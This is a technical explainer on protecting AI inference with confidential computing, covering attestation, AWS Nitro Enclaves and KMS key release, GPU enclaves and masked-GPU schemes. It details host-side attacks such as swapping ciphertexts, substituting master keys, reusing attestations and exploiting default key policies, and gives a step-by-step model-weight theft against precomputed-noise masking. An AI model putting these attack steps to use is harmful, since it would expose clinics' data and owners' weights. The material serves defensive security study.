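The press covered the research under headlines such as SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026), writing for the confidential computing vendor Anjuna, objects that the flaw lies in the link between the evidence and the connection, and that the enclave's isolation still works and its evidence is still genuine. Van Lare is right, and the repair requires no change to the chips. But the flaw would still expose the clinic's note, so a vendor cannot promise privacy based on sound hardware alone.

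Van Lare recommends attesting each enclave first, giving a shared secret only to those that pass, and using that secret to set up the connection. An impostor without the secret could not take part. This suits services in which several enclaves communicate, but the clinic's computer is usually not an enclave.

Van Lare also overstates the method by claiming that it makes diversion impossible. A machine with a stolen attestation key could pass the check and receive the secret. The secret also has to reach the right enclave, so the sender must encrypt it with a key identified in the evidence.

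### Why the clinic must verify before it sends the note

Suppose the clinic sends its note before checking an attestation document, and receives one only with the summary. The document might even contain a hash of the summary, proving that the genuine enclave wrote it. But the parent could have read the note before passing it to that enclave. The check would still succeed, and the clinic could not undo the disclosure.

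A user who only wants to know which software produced an answer can check after receiving it, but to keep the note private, the clinic must finish the check before sending it. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues do not allow either side to send application data until attestation is complete. They also forbid TLS's shortcuts for resuming an earlier connection, because a client might send data over the resumed connection before checking it. In tests of AEGIS, the wait was only milliseconds.

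The clinic must then send the note over the same connection it checked. Project Eleven, a company working on post-quantum cryptography, warns that two separate HTTPS requests can reach different servers, so an attacker could let the first one through to the enclave and redirect the second. If the connection breaks, the clinic's software must verify again before it resends anything.

### Verification in a browser

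Ordinary browsers do not check attestations, and the code on a web page cannot read the TLS certificate or the connection's secrets. Project Eleven therefore adds a second layer of encryption for visitors to its Nitro service:

1. The page opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open for many messages, and sends a new public key over it.
2. The enclave uses this key to create a shared secret and a ciphertext from which only the page can recover the secret.
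3. The enclave requests an attestation document containing a hash of the ciphertext and sends both to the page.
4. The page checks AWS's signature, PCR8 and the hash.
5. The page encrypts the user's data with the shared secret and sends it.

A parent that relays these messages never obtains the shared secret. But the page compares only PCR8, so it accepts any program signed with the company's key. Project Eleven chose this to simplify updates and suggests checking the other registers as a future improvement.

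The company also supplies the page that runs the check, so it could send one visitor a page without the check, and the visitor would probably not notice. The check therefore cannot protect users from the company itself, though Project Eleven says it protects them if someone puts malicious code on a server behind the service's domain.

| Who verifies | Whom the user must trust, besides AWS |
|---|---|
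| A web page from the operator | The operator, on every visit |
| A browser extension or installed program | Its developer, and whoever distributes its updates |
| An outside verification service | That service, and the software that links its result to the user's connection |
| Nobody | The operator's word |

An outside service also learns when the user connects and to which enclave. The clinic would be better off with an installed program, preferably one with public source code, from someone other than the operator. The clinic could then have one version audited and keep using it, whereas the code on a web page can change with every visit.

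## Releasing keys and model weights only to the right enclave

The model owner, like the clinic, has to check an enclave before trusting it. To avoid doing this by hand every time the operator restarts one, the owner can leave the encrypted weights on the operator's disk and let AWS Key Management Service (KMS) control the decryption key. KMS checks each attestation and releases the key only to an approved enclave.

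### Envelope encryption

Suppose the owner wants to protect model A, the 14 GB file from the earlier example. KMS accepts at most 4,096 bytes of plaintext per request, so encrypting the file there directly would take about 3.4 million requests. The owner instead uses envelope encryption, which needs two keys:

*C* = Enc(*k*, *W*)

*E* = Enc(*K*, *k*)

Here *W* is the weights, *k* is a data key and *K* is a master key. Following AWS's instructions, the owner asks KMS for a new data key and receives it both in plaintext and encrypted under *K*. The owner encrypts the weights on its own computer, deletes the plaintext key, and gives *C* and *E* to the operator.

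The operator can safely store *E* beside *C*, because *E* is useless without *K*. According to AWS, *K* never leaves KMS's hardware security modules (devices built to protect keys) unencrypted. Anyone who wants *k* therefore has to request it from KMS, and the owner can set conditions for granting that request.

The owner can keep *K* in its own AWS account and let a role in the operator's account use it (AWS, *Allowing users in other accounts to use a KMS key*).

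### The exchange with KMS

When the operator starts the enclave, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The enclave generates an RSA key pair and keeps the private key in its memory.
2. It requests an attestation document that contains the public key.
3. It reads *C* and *E* from the operator's disk through the parent, and sends KMS a Decrypt request containing *E* and the document. The request also needs ordinary AWS credentials, which come from outside the enclave.
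4. KMS checks AWS's signature on the document, rejects it if it is more than five minutes old, and compares the PCRs with the key policy, the list of rules attached to *K*.
5. If the policy allows the request, KMS decrypts *E*, encrypts *k* with the enclave's public key, and returns the result. AWS's *Decrypt* specifies that the field that normally holds the plaintext stays empty.
6. The enclave recovers *k* with its private key and decrypts the weights into its own memory.

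The parent relays all these messages but never gets *k* in plaintext. Even if it sends the enclave's attestation document to KMS on its own, only the enclave can decrypt the reply.

According to AWS, only five KMS operations work this way: decrypting, generating a data key, generating a key pair, deriving a shared secret and producing random numbers. Encrypting is not one of them, so an enclave saving the clinic's conversation history should request a new data key and encrypt the history itself.

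AWS offers a C library for these calls, but Trail of Bits found flaws in it that a parent could use to attack the enclave, and advises developers to choose other libraries.

### Where the host can interfere

In August 2026, Trail of Bits catalogued attacks on this exchange. Some require the host only to watch traffic and change stored files, while others require it to change messages in transit, and a malicious parent can do all of these.

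#### Swapping stored ciphertexts

Suppose *K* also protects model B, an older model that makes more mistakes. The operator replaces A's two files with B's. The enclave is genuine and *K* is the right master key, so KMS returns B's data key and the enclave runs the wrong model.

The defence is an encryption context, a set of non-secret labels that KMS binds to a ciphertext. The owner encrypts A's data key with the labels "model: A" and "version: 3". The enclave must supply exactly the same labels to decrypt it, so a request with B's file fails. Including the version also stops the operator from rolling back to an earlier release of A. AWS's *Encryption context* warns that the labels appear in plaintext in its logs, so they should not include sensitive data such as a patient's name.

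The labels have to come from the measured program. If the enclave read them from a file on the operator's disk, the operator could swap that file too.

Labels also fail if the operator has permission to encrypt or generate data keys under *K*, because the operator could then create a data key with the correct labels and use it to encrypt any weights. The owner needs this permission while preparing the files, but Trail of Bits recommends revoking it for parties outside the enclave after initial setup. A hash of the weights in the image would also reveal the substitution.

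A similar problem arises if one data key encrypts several files, such as the weights and an adapter, because the operator could swap the files without changing *E*. The owner can prevent this by binding a label to each file when encrypting it.

#### Substituting the master key

A Decrypt request does not have to name a master key, because KMS can identify it from metadata in *E*. This helps customers who have lost track of their keys, but it also lets the operator substitute its own. The operator can create a master key *K*′, encrypt a data key under it, use that data key to encrypt a model of its choice, and replace both files with its own. If the enclave names no key, KMS uses *K*′ and the request succeeds.

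The enclave would then run the operator's model. If it also used *K*′ to protect the clinic's history, the operator could ask KMS to decrypt that history.

The developer can prevent this by writing *K*'s full identifier into the image. The enclave sends the identifier with every request and checks that the reply contains the same one. A short alias is riskier because the key it refers to depends on the AWS account and region. A parent that supplies the enclave's credentials could use ones from another account, where the same alias refers to a different key. Trail of Bits therefore recommends also including the expected role in the measured image and having the enclave check that its credentials match that role.

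#### Reusing an attestation

KMS ignores the nonce and user data in an attestation document, so a parent that has a copy of the document can reuse it for five minutes in any number of requests, with any of the five operations and any ciphertext. The parent cannot read the replies, but it can deliver them to the enclave at the wrong time.

This can defeat the encryption context. When the enclave requests A's data key with the correct labels, the parent copies the document and sends its own request for B's key, with B's labels. KMS replies with B's key, encrypted with the enclave's public key. The parent then delivers this reply in place of the real one and supplies B's encrypted weights.

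The enclave can prevent the parent from swapping replies by opening its own TLS connection to KMS. The parent then cannot see the attestation document in the request or replace the reply. The operator might still get a fresh document by posing as a client of the service, but it could not read KMS's replies or insert them into the enclave's connection.

#### Altering requests and replies

AWS's signature covers the attestation document but not the rest of the request. Without TLS, the parent could replace *K*'s identifier with that of *K*′ in the request and change it back in the reply, so even writing *K*'s identifier into the image would not prevent the substitution.

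The parent could also bypass KMS. The enclave's public key is not secret, so anyone can encrypt a data key with it. Suppose the enclave requests a new key to protect the clinic's history. The parent generates a key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key, and returns it as KMS's reply. The enclave then encrypts the history with a key the operator knows and stores the encrypted history on the operator's disk.

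Trail of Bits considers such attacks basically impossible to prevent without a secure channel. The TLS connection has to start inside the enclave, and the image should contain the Amazon certificate that the enclave uses to recognise KMS. If the enclave got its list of trusted certificates from the parent, the parent could pose as KMS.

TLS does not protect the files on the operator's disk, so the enclave still needs the labels and the fixed key identifier. The connection also probably ends outside KMS's hardware security modules, which means an AWS insider could in theory interfere.

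### Choosing the policy's conditions

A key policy consists of statements that allow or deny operations to particular users or roles. The owner could allow the operator's role to decrypt only when PCR0 in the request's attestation document has an approved value. A request without an attestation document cannot meet that condition, so the statement does not allow it.

| Condition | Which enclaves meet it | What the owner must do after a software update |
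|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | Those running one exact image | Add the new value and remove the old one |
| PCR8 | Those running any image signed with a particular certificate | Nothing, as long as the certificate stays the same |
| PCR3 | Those whose parent had a particular role at launch | Nothing |
| PCR4 | Those on one parent instance | Nothing, unless the operator moves to another instance |

PCR0 gives the model owner the most control, because the owner can examine one image and approve only that image. But even a small bug fix then requires changing the policy.

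PCR8 avoids this, but the holder of the signing key decides which programs get the weights. If the operator holds the key, it could sign a program that copies the decrypted weights to the parent, and KMS would release *k* to that program. The owner would have to sign the images itself or find a signer it trusts. Old images with known bugs would also keep their access. Trail of Bits notes that fewer people need permission to edit the key policy with PCR8, which is a security advantage, though someone has to protect the signing key instead.

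PCR8 can still require policy changes, because it is a hash of the certificate. AWS's sample command creates a certificate that lasts 20 days, and an image with an expired certificate will not start. A renewed certificate has a different hash, so the owner would need to update the policy at each renewal.

Adding PCR3 makes it harder for outsiders to use a copy of the image on their own instance, where side-channel attacks might be easier, but it does not restrict the operator. AWS recommends combining PCR3 with PCR8, but a cautious model owner could combine it with PCR0.

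The owner can also check which images have used the key. Whenever an enclave makes an attested request, AWS records its identifier and PCR0 in CloudTrail, the log of customers' activity. In *Your LLM Runs in a Nitro Enclave. Who’s Checking the Enclave?*, Ruiz and Vílchez López describe Prowler, an open-source scanner that can find policies that still admit outdated images by comparing the PCRs in key policies with a list of approved images. It also searches the logs for PCR0 values of all zeros, which reveal an enclave in debug mode, but it misses enclaves that never call KMS.

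### A policy that lets in other roles

Trail of Bits gives an example of a policy that looks strict but probably isn't. It has two statements:

| Who | What the statement allows | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The account's "root" | Every KMS operation | None |
| The enclave's role | Decrypting and generating data keys | PCR0 must match |

In a key policy, "root" stands for the whole account, so the root user and the enclave may not be the only ones able to use the key. AWS's *Default key policy* explains that a statement granting access to "root" lets the account's administrators give other users and roles access through their own permissions.

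One matching statement is enough to allow a request. An employee whose role has general KMS permissions can therefore send *E* to KMS without an attestation document and receive *k* in plaintext. The PCR0 condition doesn't block this request because it belongs to the other statement.

The mistake is easy to make because the first statement is AWS's default. KMS adds it when a developer creates a key through the API without supplying a policy, and the web console's default policy also begins with it. The statement lets the operator decrypt the weights without an enclave if *K* is in the operator's account. If *K* is in the model owner's account, the owner's administrators can do the same, as can anyone who steals their credentials.

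A model owner sharing a key across accounts could make a similar mistake. AWS's sample policy statement for sharing lets the whole external account decrypt, with no attestation condition. If the owner added it alongside the enclave's statement, the operator could decrypt outside the enclave.

Trail of Bits suggests naming a specific user or role in place of "root", or adding a statement that denies access to everyone in the account except the root user. AWS suggests changing the default statement to allow every operation except Decrypt.

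AWS's suggestion leaves at least two ways to decrypt *k* outside the enclave. A role with every other permission could edit the policy. It could also use the ReEncrypt operation, which does not support attestation, to re-encrypt *k* from *K* to another master key that the role controls, and then decrypt *k* with that key. A safer policy would deny both Decrypt and ReEncrypt to any request without an approved PCR0, since a denial overrides any permission. The policy would also have to restrict who can edit it.

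If someone gets *k*, changing the master key will not help, because they already have the data key. KMS can replace the key material behind *K*, but data keys encrypted under the old material remain usable. The owner can encrypt the weights again with a new data key, but cannot make the operator delete its copy of *C*.

### Who can change the policy

If the model owner keeps *K* in its own account, the operator cannot give itself access to the key. AWS's *PutKeyPolicy* states that nobody can change a key's policy from another account. Anyone who depends on a key in someone else's account lacks this protection. That includes the model owner if *K* is in the operator's account, and the clinic if the enclave saves its history under a key there.

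In the clinic's case, even if the attestation is valid and the source code shows that only the enclave requests the key, the operator can add a statement to the key policy that gives itself permission to decrypt. It can then read the history from its disk and restore the old policy. Even administrators who are allowed to manage a key but not use it can do this. AWS warns that they can give themselves more permissions by changing the policy or by creating a grant, a separate permission attached to the key.

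Trail of Bits describes a partial solution:

1. The operator publishes the key policy along with the enclave's source code, and includes a hash of the policy in the image.
2. Before using the key, the enclave fetches the current policy from KMS and compares its hash.
3. The policy denies everyone permission to change it, so the operator cannot alter it after the check.

KMS normally rejects a policy that would prevent its author from making further changes, so the operator has to turn off that safety check. The enclave should also check for existing grants, which the policy does not list. A key can have a second policy, managed by AWS's service for sharing resources between accounts, and the enclave would have to check that too.

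Locking the policy makes bugs harder to fix. The corrected image has a different PCR0, so it cannot decrypt the clinic's history unless the old image already contains a secure way to transfer the data. Using PCR8 instead would allow updates, but it would also let the operator sign a program that exports the history.

The lock is also not permanent, because AWS Support can restore access to a key that nobody can manage. *KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation* (Wittig, 2024) describes how one administrator, Alice, could use this procedure to take over a key that only her colleague Bob may manage. She deletes Bob's user account, changes the phone number on the AWS account to her own, and reports that the key is inaccessible. AWS confirms that no administrator can access the key, asks her to create a recovery user, and later calls the new number. After Alice confirms the request, AWS gives the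 recovery user control of the key.

*Unable to delete the KMS Customer managed keys*, a thread on AWS's user forum, describes a similar procedure and says the extra steps guard against abuse. They may stop some impostors, but the operator in the clinic's case really owns the account and would not need to lie about its identity. Trail of Bits thinks AWS is unlikely to check whether an enclave depends on the key. Once the default policy is back, the operator can decrypt the history.

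Public monitoring could alert the clinic to a changed policy, but the operator might have read the history by then. Trail of Bits also knows of no public, append-only log of KMS key policies that outsiders could verify. The clinic would be safer using a master key in its own AWS account, with a policy that lets only the approved enclave use the key. The operator could still stop the service or delete the encrypted history, but it could not change the policy or ask AWS Support to reset it.

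## Extending the boundary to a GPU

A Nitro enclave can run a model only on CPUs. Most AI services use GPUs, which do the same arithmetic many times faster. To get that speed, an operator can protect the GPU along with the virtual machine that uses it, or leave the GPU unprotected and disguise the data it receives.

### What a Nitro enclave can run

AWS describes the isolation of Nitro Enclaves as "CPU-based technology" and mentions only processors and memory as resources for an enclave. Its user guide doesn't explicitly prohibit accelerators, but it describes no way to assign one to an enclave. AWS also bars some GPU instances from creating enclaves, including p6-b200, which has NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. On other GPU instances, the GPU stays with the parent instance, where the operator could read whatever the enclave sent to the GPU.

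A model can still run on the enclave's processors. AWS demonstrates this in a blog post for healthcare customers, using a publicly available model. The model's weights are encrypted, and only a verified enclave can decrypt them.

Enclave memory limits the size of the model. Model A has 14 GB of weights and would need 28 to 35 GB of enclave memory if the enclave stored them as ordinary files. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 GB before any such overhead. A model of that size did not fit in the memory of one processor socket on the test machine Chrapek and colleagues used. A Nitro enclave must take all its memory from one NUMA node, so an enclave on such a machine could not have held the model.

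Memory also limits speed, because the processor has to read nearly all the weights to produce one token for one user. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern server processors read at most about 500 GB per second, while an NVIDIA H20 GPU reads up to 4,000 GB. Model A could therefore produce at most 36 tokens per second on the processor and 286 on the GPU. The 70-billion-weight model could produce at most 3.6 on the processor, or one every 280 milliseconds. Chrapek and colleagues use 200 milliseconds per word, an average reading speed, as the slowest acceptable speed for a usable service.

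The measurements fit this estimate. Llama 2 with 7 billion weights easily met the target inside Intel's enclaves, but the 70-billion-weight version missed it even with two CPU sockets. The experiments did not include Nitro, and the closest equivalent was an ordinary virtual machine, which was 2% to 5% slower than the bare hardware. A clinic that summarizes one note at a time could therefore use a small model in a Nitro enclave, but a large one would be too slow.

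### EC2 instance attestation

In September 2025, AWS introduced EC2 instance attestation, which lets a whole virtual machine, including one with GPUs or AI chips, prove what software it started with. Customers could already lock their own administrators out of an instance, but AWS (2025) acknowledged that they previously had no way to verify that a given instance was configured this way.

The feature has two parts, a measured disk image and a virtual security chip. EC2 instances start from an Amazon Machine Image (AMI), and AWS's *Attestable AMIs* describes a version with a hash that covers all its contents, including the applications and the boot process. The Nitro System provides the chip, called NitroTPM, which follows the TPM 2.0 standard that many PCs also use. During start-up, the bootloader and operating system store software hashes in the chip. According to AWS's *Get the NitroTPM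 Attestation Document* (2025), a program on the instance can then request a signed attestation document, which KMS can require before releasing keys.

An attested instance has no parent instance. It runs on AWS's hypervisor, which the customer has to trust. The operator is still an adversary, but now attacks from outside through the AWS account, or from inside through whatever access the image allows.

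| | Nitro enclave | Attested EC2 instance |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Processors and memory from a parent | A whole instance, including any GPUs |
| Network and disk | None, except through the parent | Its own |
| What keeps the operator out | The hypervisor, and the lack of any way to log in | An image with no way to log in |
| What PCR4 records | The parent's instance ID | The programs that run during boot |
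| Who must be trusted | AWS, and whoever wrote the enclave's software | AWS, and whoever built the image |

PCR4 differs between the two systems, so an operator cannot copy a key policy from one to the other unchanged. Educative's *How EC2 instance attestation replaces implied trust* explains this difference for NitroTPM.

AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* uses the term "isolated compute environment" for an instance in which administrators have no interactive access or other route to the data. AWS provides a sample image description for such an instance but leaves the configuration to the customer. The clinic or an auditor therefore has to check that the image contains no login for the operator, as with a confidential virtual machine.

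The measurements also reflect only the state at boot. If someone changed the software on a running instance, the document would not show it until the next restart, and then only if the change persisted. The image therefore has to prevent such changes, which is harder than in an enclave because the instance has a network card, a disk and usually a much larger operating system.

### How a GPU becomes confidential

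A customer who also wants to exclude the cloud provider needs a GPU that protects itself from the hypervisor. NVIDIA introduced this feature with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPU works with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory SEV-SNP or TDX protects. The October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes the process on AMD machines:

1. The GPU starts up. Circuitry on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on all firmware before running it, and the GPU measures its software and configuration.
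2. The host gives the virtual machine the expected measurements, which Meta has downloaded from NVIDIA.
3. The virtual machine gets a signed attestation report from the GPU, verifies it and compares the measurements. Meta's software also contains a list of permitted firmware versions. If a check fails, the virtual machine shuts down.
4. NVIDIA's driver, inside the virtual machine, sets up an encrypted session with the GPU over PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU. The encryption also detects any changes to the data.

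In this mode the GPU locks its hardware debugging port (JTAG) and its performance counters, which could otherwise reveal information about the computation to the host.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data and copies it to a "bounce buffer" in memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext from there and decrypts it on the chip.

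In Meta's design, the user's phone checks the virtual machine, and the measured software in the virtual machine checks the GPU. In the Stanford chat system described in Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), the user's computer requests attestations from both the virtual machine and the GPU before sending anything. *TEE.fail* demonstrated that a GPU's attestation is not enough by itself, because it doesn't identify the software that uses the GPU.

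### What Hopper exposes and Blackwell encrypts

The H100 does not encrypt its memory. Someone with physical access could in theory tap the memory's connections or read leftover data after a reset. Meta considers both attacks difficult because the memory sits in the same package as the processor and transfers data very quickly, and because the GPU locks access to it during resets.

Hopper also leaves NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted. A large model spread over several GPUs sends intermediate results over this link, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct users' text from those results. To guard against this, Meta relies partly on the link's speed and the current lack of commercial equipment for tapping it. Such arguments deserve caution because researchers cheaply built their own equipment for the memory-bus attacks on processors.

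Operators can avoid NVLink by sending the data through the CPUs, but this is slow. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between confidential single-GPU machines, compared with 40 GB per second between ordinary ones.

Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts both the GPU's memory and NVLink. Chrapek and colleagues could not measure the effect on performance, because no cloud provider offered Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode at the time. They expected a noticeable slowdown, since memory encryption was a major source of overhead on the processors they tested. In October 2026, Meta still described its service as running on the H100 and was evaluating hardware that encrypts NVLink.

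### A worked system: WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta owns the data centres and also operates the service, so it controls the host at every level. When a user asks for a summary of unread messages, the request travels as follows:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it runs a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying the user.
2. It encrypts a connection request for Meta's gateway and sends it through a relay outside Meta, for which Meta works with the network company Fastly. The relay removes the phone's IP address and cannot read the request.
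3. The gateway checks the credential and chooses a virtual machine running the orchestrator. Meta does not know which user it is choosing for.
4. The phone opens an attested TLS connection to that virtual machine. It checks AMD's signature and confirms that Cloudflare has recorded the software in a log.
5. The phone sends the messages. The orchestrator passes them to models in other virtual machines, over connections that it attests in the same way.
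6. The orchestrator combines the results and returns the encrypted summary.

The phone relies on the orchestrator's measured code to check the machines that run the models. To keep an outdated orchestrator from applying checks that are too weak, the phone sends it the current time and the minimum firmware versions the phone accepts. The orchestrator compares these with its own values and uses the later time and the higher minimum versions.

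The relay makes it harder to target one person. Suppose an insider has compromised one of 1,000 machines. If Meta knew who was connecting, the insider could direct a particular user to that machine. With random selection, each connection has a 0.1% chance of reaching the compromised machine. Ten forced reconnections would raise the chance to about 1%, which is why Meta strictly limits retries. For some features, traffic then goes directly to the chosen machine, and Meta may see the phone's IP address.

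The service stores no conversations. The phone sends the history with every request, and the model's server discards its intermediate results afterwards, so the server must process the earlier text again to answer a follow-up question.

Meta needs to maintain machines that its engineers cannot log in to. The virtual machine has no ordinary network card and communicates over a vsock, as a Nitro enclave does. Until it creates its TLS key, it can export logs freely because it holds no user data yet. After that, text logs can leave only if they match a list of approved messages in the measured image. The host also receives numerical counters and coarse readings of processor use, GPU use, temperature and power draw, all of which belong in the service's leakage profile.

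### The cost of protection

Chrapek and colleagues measured how much slower Llama 2 ran with protection than without it on the same kind of hardware:

| System | Throughput lost | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, one socket | About 4–5% | Memory encryption, switching in and out of the enclave |
| Intel TDX, one socket | About 5–10% | Running in a virtual machine, memory encryption |
| Intel TDX, two sockets | 12–24% | Encrypted traffic between sockets, poor placement of data in memory |
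| NVIDIA H100 | About 4–8% | Encrypted transfers over PCIe, starting programs on the GPU |

On the H100, the performance loss shrank with longer prompts or larger batches because the GPU spent more time computing for each transfer.

Settings can affect performance more than the choice of enclave. In testing, enabling a common Intel option that divides each socket into smaller memory regions raised the performance loss from about 5% to 42%, because the enclave software did not place data in the right regions.

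These losses are small compared with the speed difference between CPUs and GPUs. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) found that an unprotected GPU was 10 to 27 times faster than a TDX virtual machine with no GPU, in tests with models of 3 to 4 billion weights.

A CPU can still be cheaper when there are few requests to handle. Chrapek and colleagues calculated that generating text with the 7-billion-weight model cost up to twice as much on a confidential H100 as in TDX. The CPU lost this advantage when the machine handled 128 prompts at a time, and longer prompts also favoured the GPU. CPUs might therefore save money for a single clinic, but probably not for a service used by hundreds of clinics.

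### Sending masked data to an ordinary GPU

Confidential GPUs are expensive and scarce, so researchers have looked for ways to use ordinary ones. In Slalom, a 2019 system by Tramèr and Boneh, the enclave adds random noise to its data and lets an untrusted GPU do the matrix multiplications. If *W* is a matrix of weights, *x* the secret data and *m* the random mask, the enclave recovers the answer by subtraction:

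*W*(*x* + *m*) − *Wm* = *Wx*

For example, let the rows of *W* be (2, 1) and (0, 3), and let *x* = (4, 5) and *m* = (10, −7). The GPU receives only *x* + *m* = (14, −2) and returns (26, −6). The enclave subtracts *Wm* = (13, −21) and gets (13, 15), which equals *Wx*.

The difficulty is that computing *Wm* takes as much work as computing *Wx*. Some designs avoid this by preparing a small set of noise vectors *n*₁, …, *n*ₖ and their products with *W* in advance. For each new mask, the enclave chooses random numbers *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ and computes

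*m* = *a*₁*n*₁ + … + *a*ₖ*n*ₖ

It gets *Wm* by combining the stored products in the same way. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) measured the benefit on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. For a 128-token prompt, the first token took 3.61 seconds with ten prepared vectors and 187 seconds with fresh noise.

#### The February 2026 break

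The shortcut is insecure because the masks are no longer fully random. Suppose there is only one noise vector, (1, 2), so every mask is a multiple of it. For secret data (*x*₁, *x*₂), the GPU receives (*x*₁ + *a*, *x*₂ + 2*a*). If it doubles the first number and subtracts the second, *a* cancels out, leaving 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, which depends only on the secret data. With ten noise vectors and data of 14,336 numbers, an attacker can cancel the noise in the same way and keep nearly all the information about the data.

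Saini and colleagues used this to steal a model protected by a scheme based on TransLinkGuard. That system puts the weights on the GPU in a secretly shuffled order, which only the enclave knows. The attacker controls the host and can choose what the GPU sends to the enclave:

1. The attacker sends zeros. The enclave adds a mask, shuffles the numbers and returns them, so the reply consists only of shuffled noise.
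2. After slightly more than ten replies, the attacker can calculate a filter that removes all such noise.
3. The attacker sends a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, and filters the reply. The result reveals where the enclave moved the first number.
4. The attacker repeats this for every position, then continues with the next set of weights.

Recovering one layer's secret order took about 6 minutes for the 8-billion-weight model and 101 minutes for one with 405 billion. The stolen copy of the smaller model scored the same as the original on a mathematics test. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the enclave. Using more noise vectors only lengthened the attack, in proportion to their number.

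A second attack defeated Soter and TSQP, which hide test inputs among the real data to check whether the GPU computes correctly. The enclave builds these tests from a fixed set of vectors, so an attacker can learn to recognise them, return correct results for them and falsify everything else.

Saini and colleagues ran the attacks on simulations of these protocols rather than on deployed products. This limitation matters little here, because the attacks exploit the mathematics of the masks and don't require any flaw in the enclave.

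#### Masks that the enclave uses only once

SpliTEE, by Batan Arachchige and colleagues, prepares its masks in advance but uses each one only once. It is designed to hide the user's prompt from the company that runs the model, as the clinic wants. Without masks, an attacker could reconstruct prompts from the GPU's data with almost 80% accuracy, but masking reduced the same attack to little better than guessing common words.

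The system took an average of 8.4 times as long as an unprotected GPU, compared with 14 times for running everything in TDX. The enclave still has to compute *Wm* for each mask, but does so before the request arrives. A service that is busy all day would have to do this work while answering users, which could remove much of the gain.

Earlier systems such as Slalom convert the model's numbers to whole numbers so that a mask can hide them perfectly. SpliTEE keeps decimal numbers, which makes its answers more accurate but requires a compromise on how much noise to use as a mask. A larger mask hides more, but it also causes rounding errors that make the answer less accurate. For example, a computer that stores seven digits would round 0.1234567 + 10,000 to 10,000.12, and subtracting 10,000 would leave only 0.12.

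A parameter, *ε*, controls this trade-off, and smaller values add more noise. At *ε* = 1, someone who sees one masked value and must choose between two equally likely inputs can be right at most 69% of the time. At this setting, 84% of the model's answers were identical to those from an unprotected GPU.

The protection weakens as the GPU sees more masked values. By the rule that Batan Arachchige and colleagues use for adding up privacy losses, *n* tokens and *N* operations give a total of

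*ε*√(*nN*)

For their Llama model, *N* is 169 for a single pass. A 100-token prompt would therefore raise the total from 1 to about 130, which makes the formal guarantee practically worthless. The researchers acknowledge that a full account should include every operation, but say this would take an overwhelming amount of noise. The evidence for privacy is therefore mainly that their own reconstruction attack failed, and a better attack might succeed.

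SpliTEE also assumes that the GPU computes honestly, so it does not check the GPU's results. The operator could alter them and change the clinic's summary without reading the note. VeriAttn, by Chen and colleagues, has the enclave verify the GPU's work on attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. For 6,000-token prompts, it produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as an earlier way of dividing the work. However, it does not try to hide the prompt from the GPU.

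## What a valid attestation says about how an AI system behaves

When the clinic's software accepts an attestation, it has checked a signature and compared some hashes. The clinic wants to know whether the service will keep its note private and write a sound summary. Getting from those checks to that conclusion takes six steps, and the attestation covers the first and part of the second.

| Link in the chain | What supports it | How it can fail |
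|---|---|---|
| 1. The platform is genuine | A signature that leads back to AWS, AMD or Intel | Someone has stolen a signing key |
| 2. The hash matches a known build | A published list of measurements | The operator gave this customer a special value |
| 3. The build comes from known source code | Independent people rebuild it | Nobody can rebuild it, or nobody does |
| 4. Someone competent reviewed the source | An audit | The reviewer missed a flaw |
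| 5. Nothing subverts the program while it runs | Isolation and sound code | An attacker exploits a bug, or sends in a harmful unmeasured input |
| 6. The model's outputs are acceptable | Tests and filters | The model meets an input that nobody tested |

If the clinic were 95% sure of each of the six links, and the doubts were independent, it would be only about 74% sure of the conclusion (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74).

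### A genuine platform

Researchers have stolen attestation keys from Intel and AMD machines, so a correct signature is strong evidence but not proof. As a precaution, a verifier can require attestations from two unrelated platforms. The security firm Distrust is designing EnclaveOS, an operating system for enclaves, so that a verifier can reject a machine unless several kinds of hardware report the same measurements. The prototype works only on AWS Nitro so far.

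*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), which presents a design for testing AI models inside enclaves, points out a drawback of using several platforms. If the same test runs on two platforms, an attacker must break both to fake the result, but can steal the secret weights by breaking either one, because both hold a copy.

### Where the expected hash comes from

The clinic needs an expected value to compare with PCR0. The FOSDEM talk *Reproducible builds for confidential computing* notes that users often get the expected values from a third party and cannot audit their origin. If the operator emails the value to the clinic, a match shows only that the enclave runs what the operator intended. The operator could also send this one clinic the value of an altered image that copies the clinic's notes.

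A transparency log makes such a special release visible. It is a public record to which the operator adds an entry for every release, and from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, called the tree head, is left. The company that runs the log signs it. With four entries, the tree head is

head = *H*(*H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄))

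where *h*₁ to *h*₄ are the hashes of the entries. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the company supplies *h*₄ and *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂). The clinic computes *h*₃ itself, combines the three values and checks that it gets the signed head. For a log with a million entries, this inclusion proof needs only about 20 hashes. A consistency proof shows in a similar way that a newer tree head extends an older one, so that no earlier entry has disappeared.

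In AEGIS, the router for coding assistants, the customer's software requires both proofs before it accepts a measurement. When Xie and colleagues tested the software against a live public log, it rejected a release that was missing from the log, a release that differed from its log entry, and a log with a forked or shortened history.

Someone running the log dishonestly could still show the clinic one history and the auditors another, each internally consistent. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that no single customer can detect this, so outside witnesses have to compare the tree heads that different users receive. Someone also has to examine the entries, because every inclusion proof will still be correct if the operator logs a harmful image.

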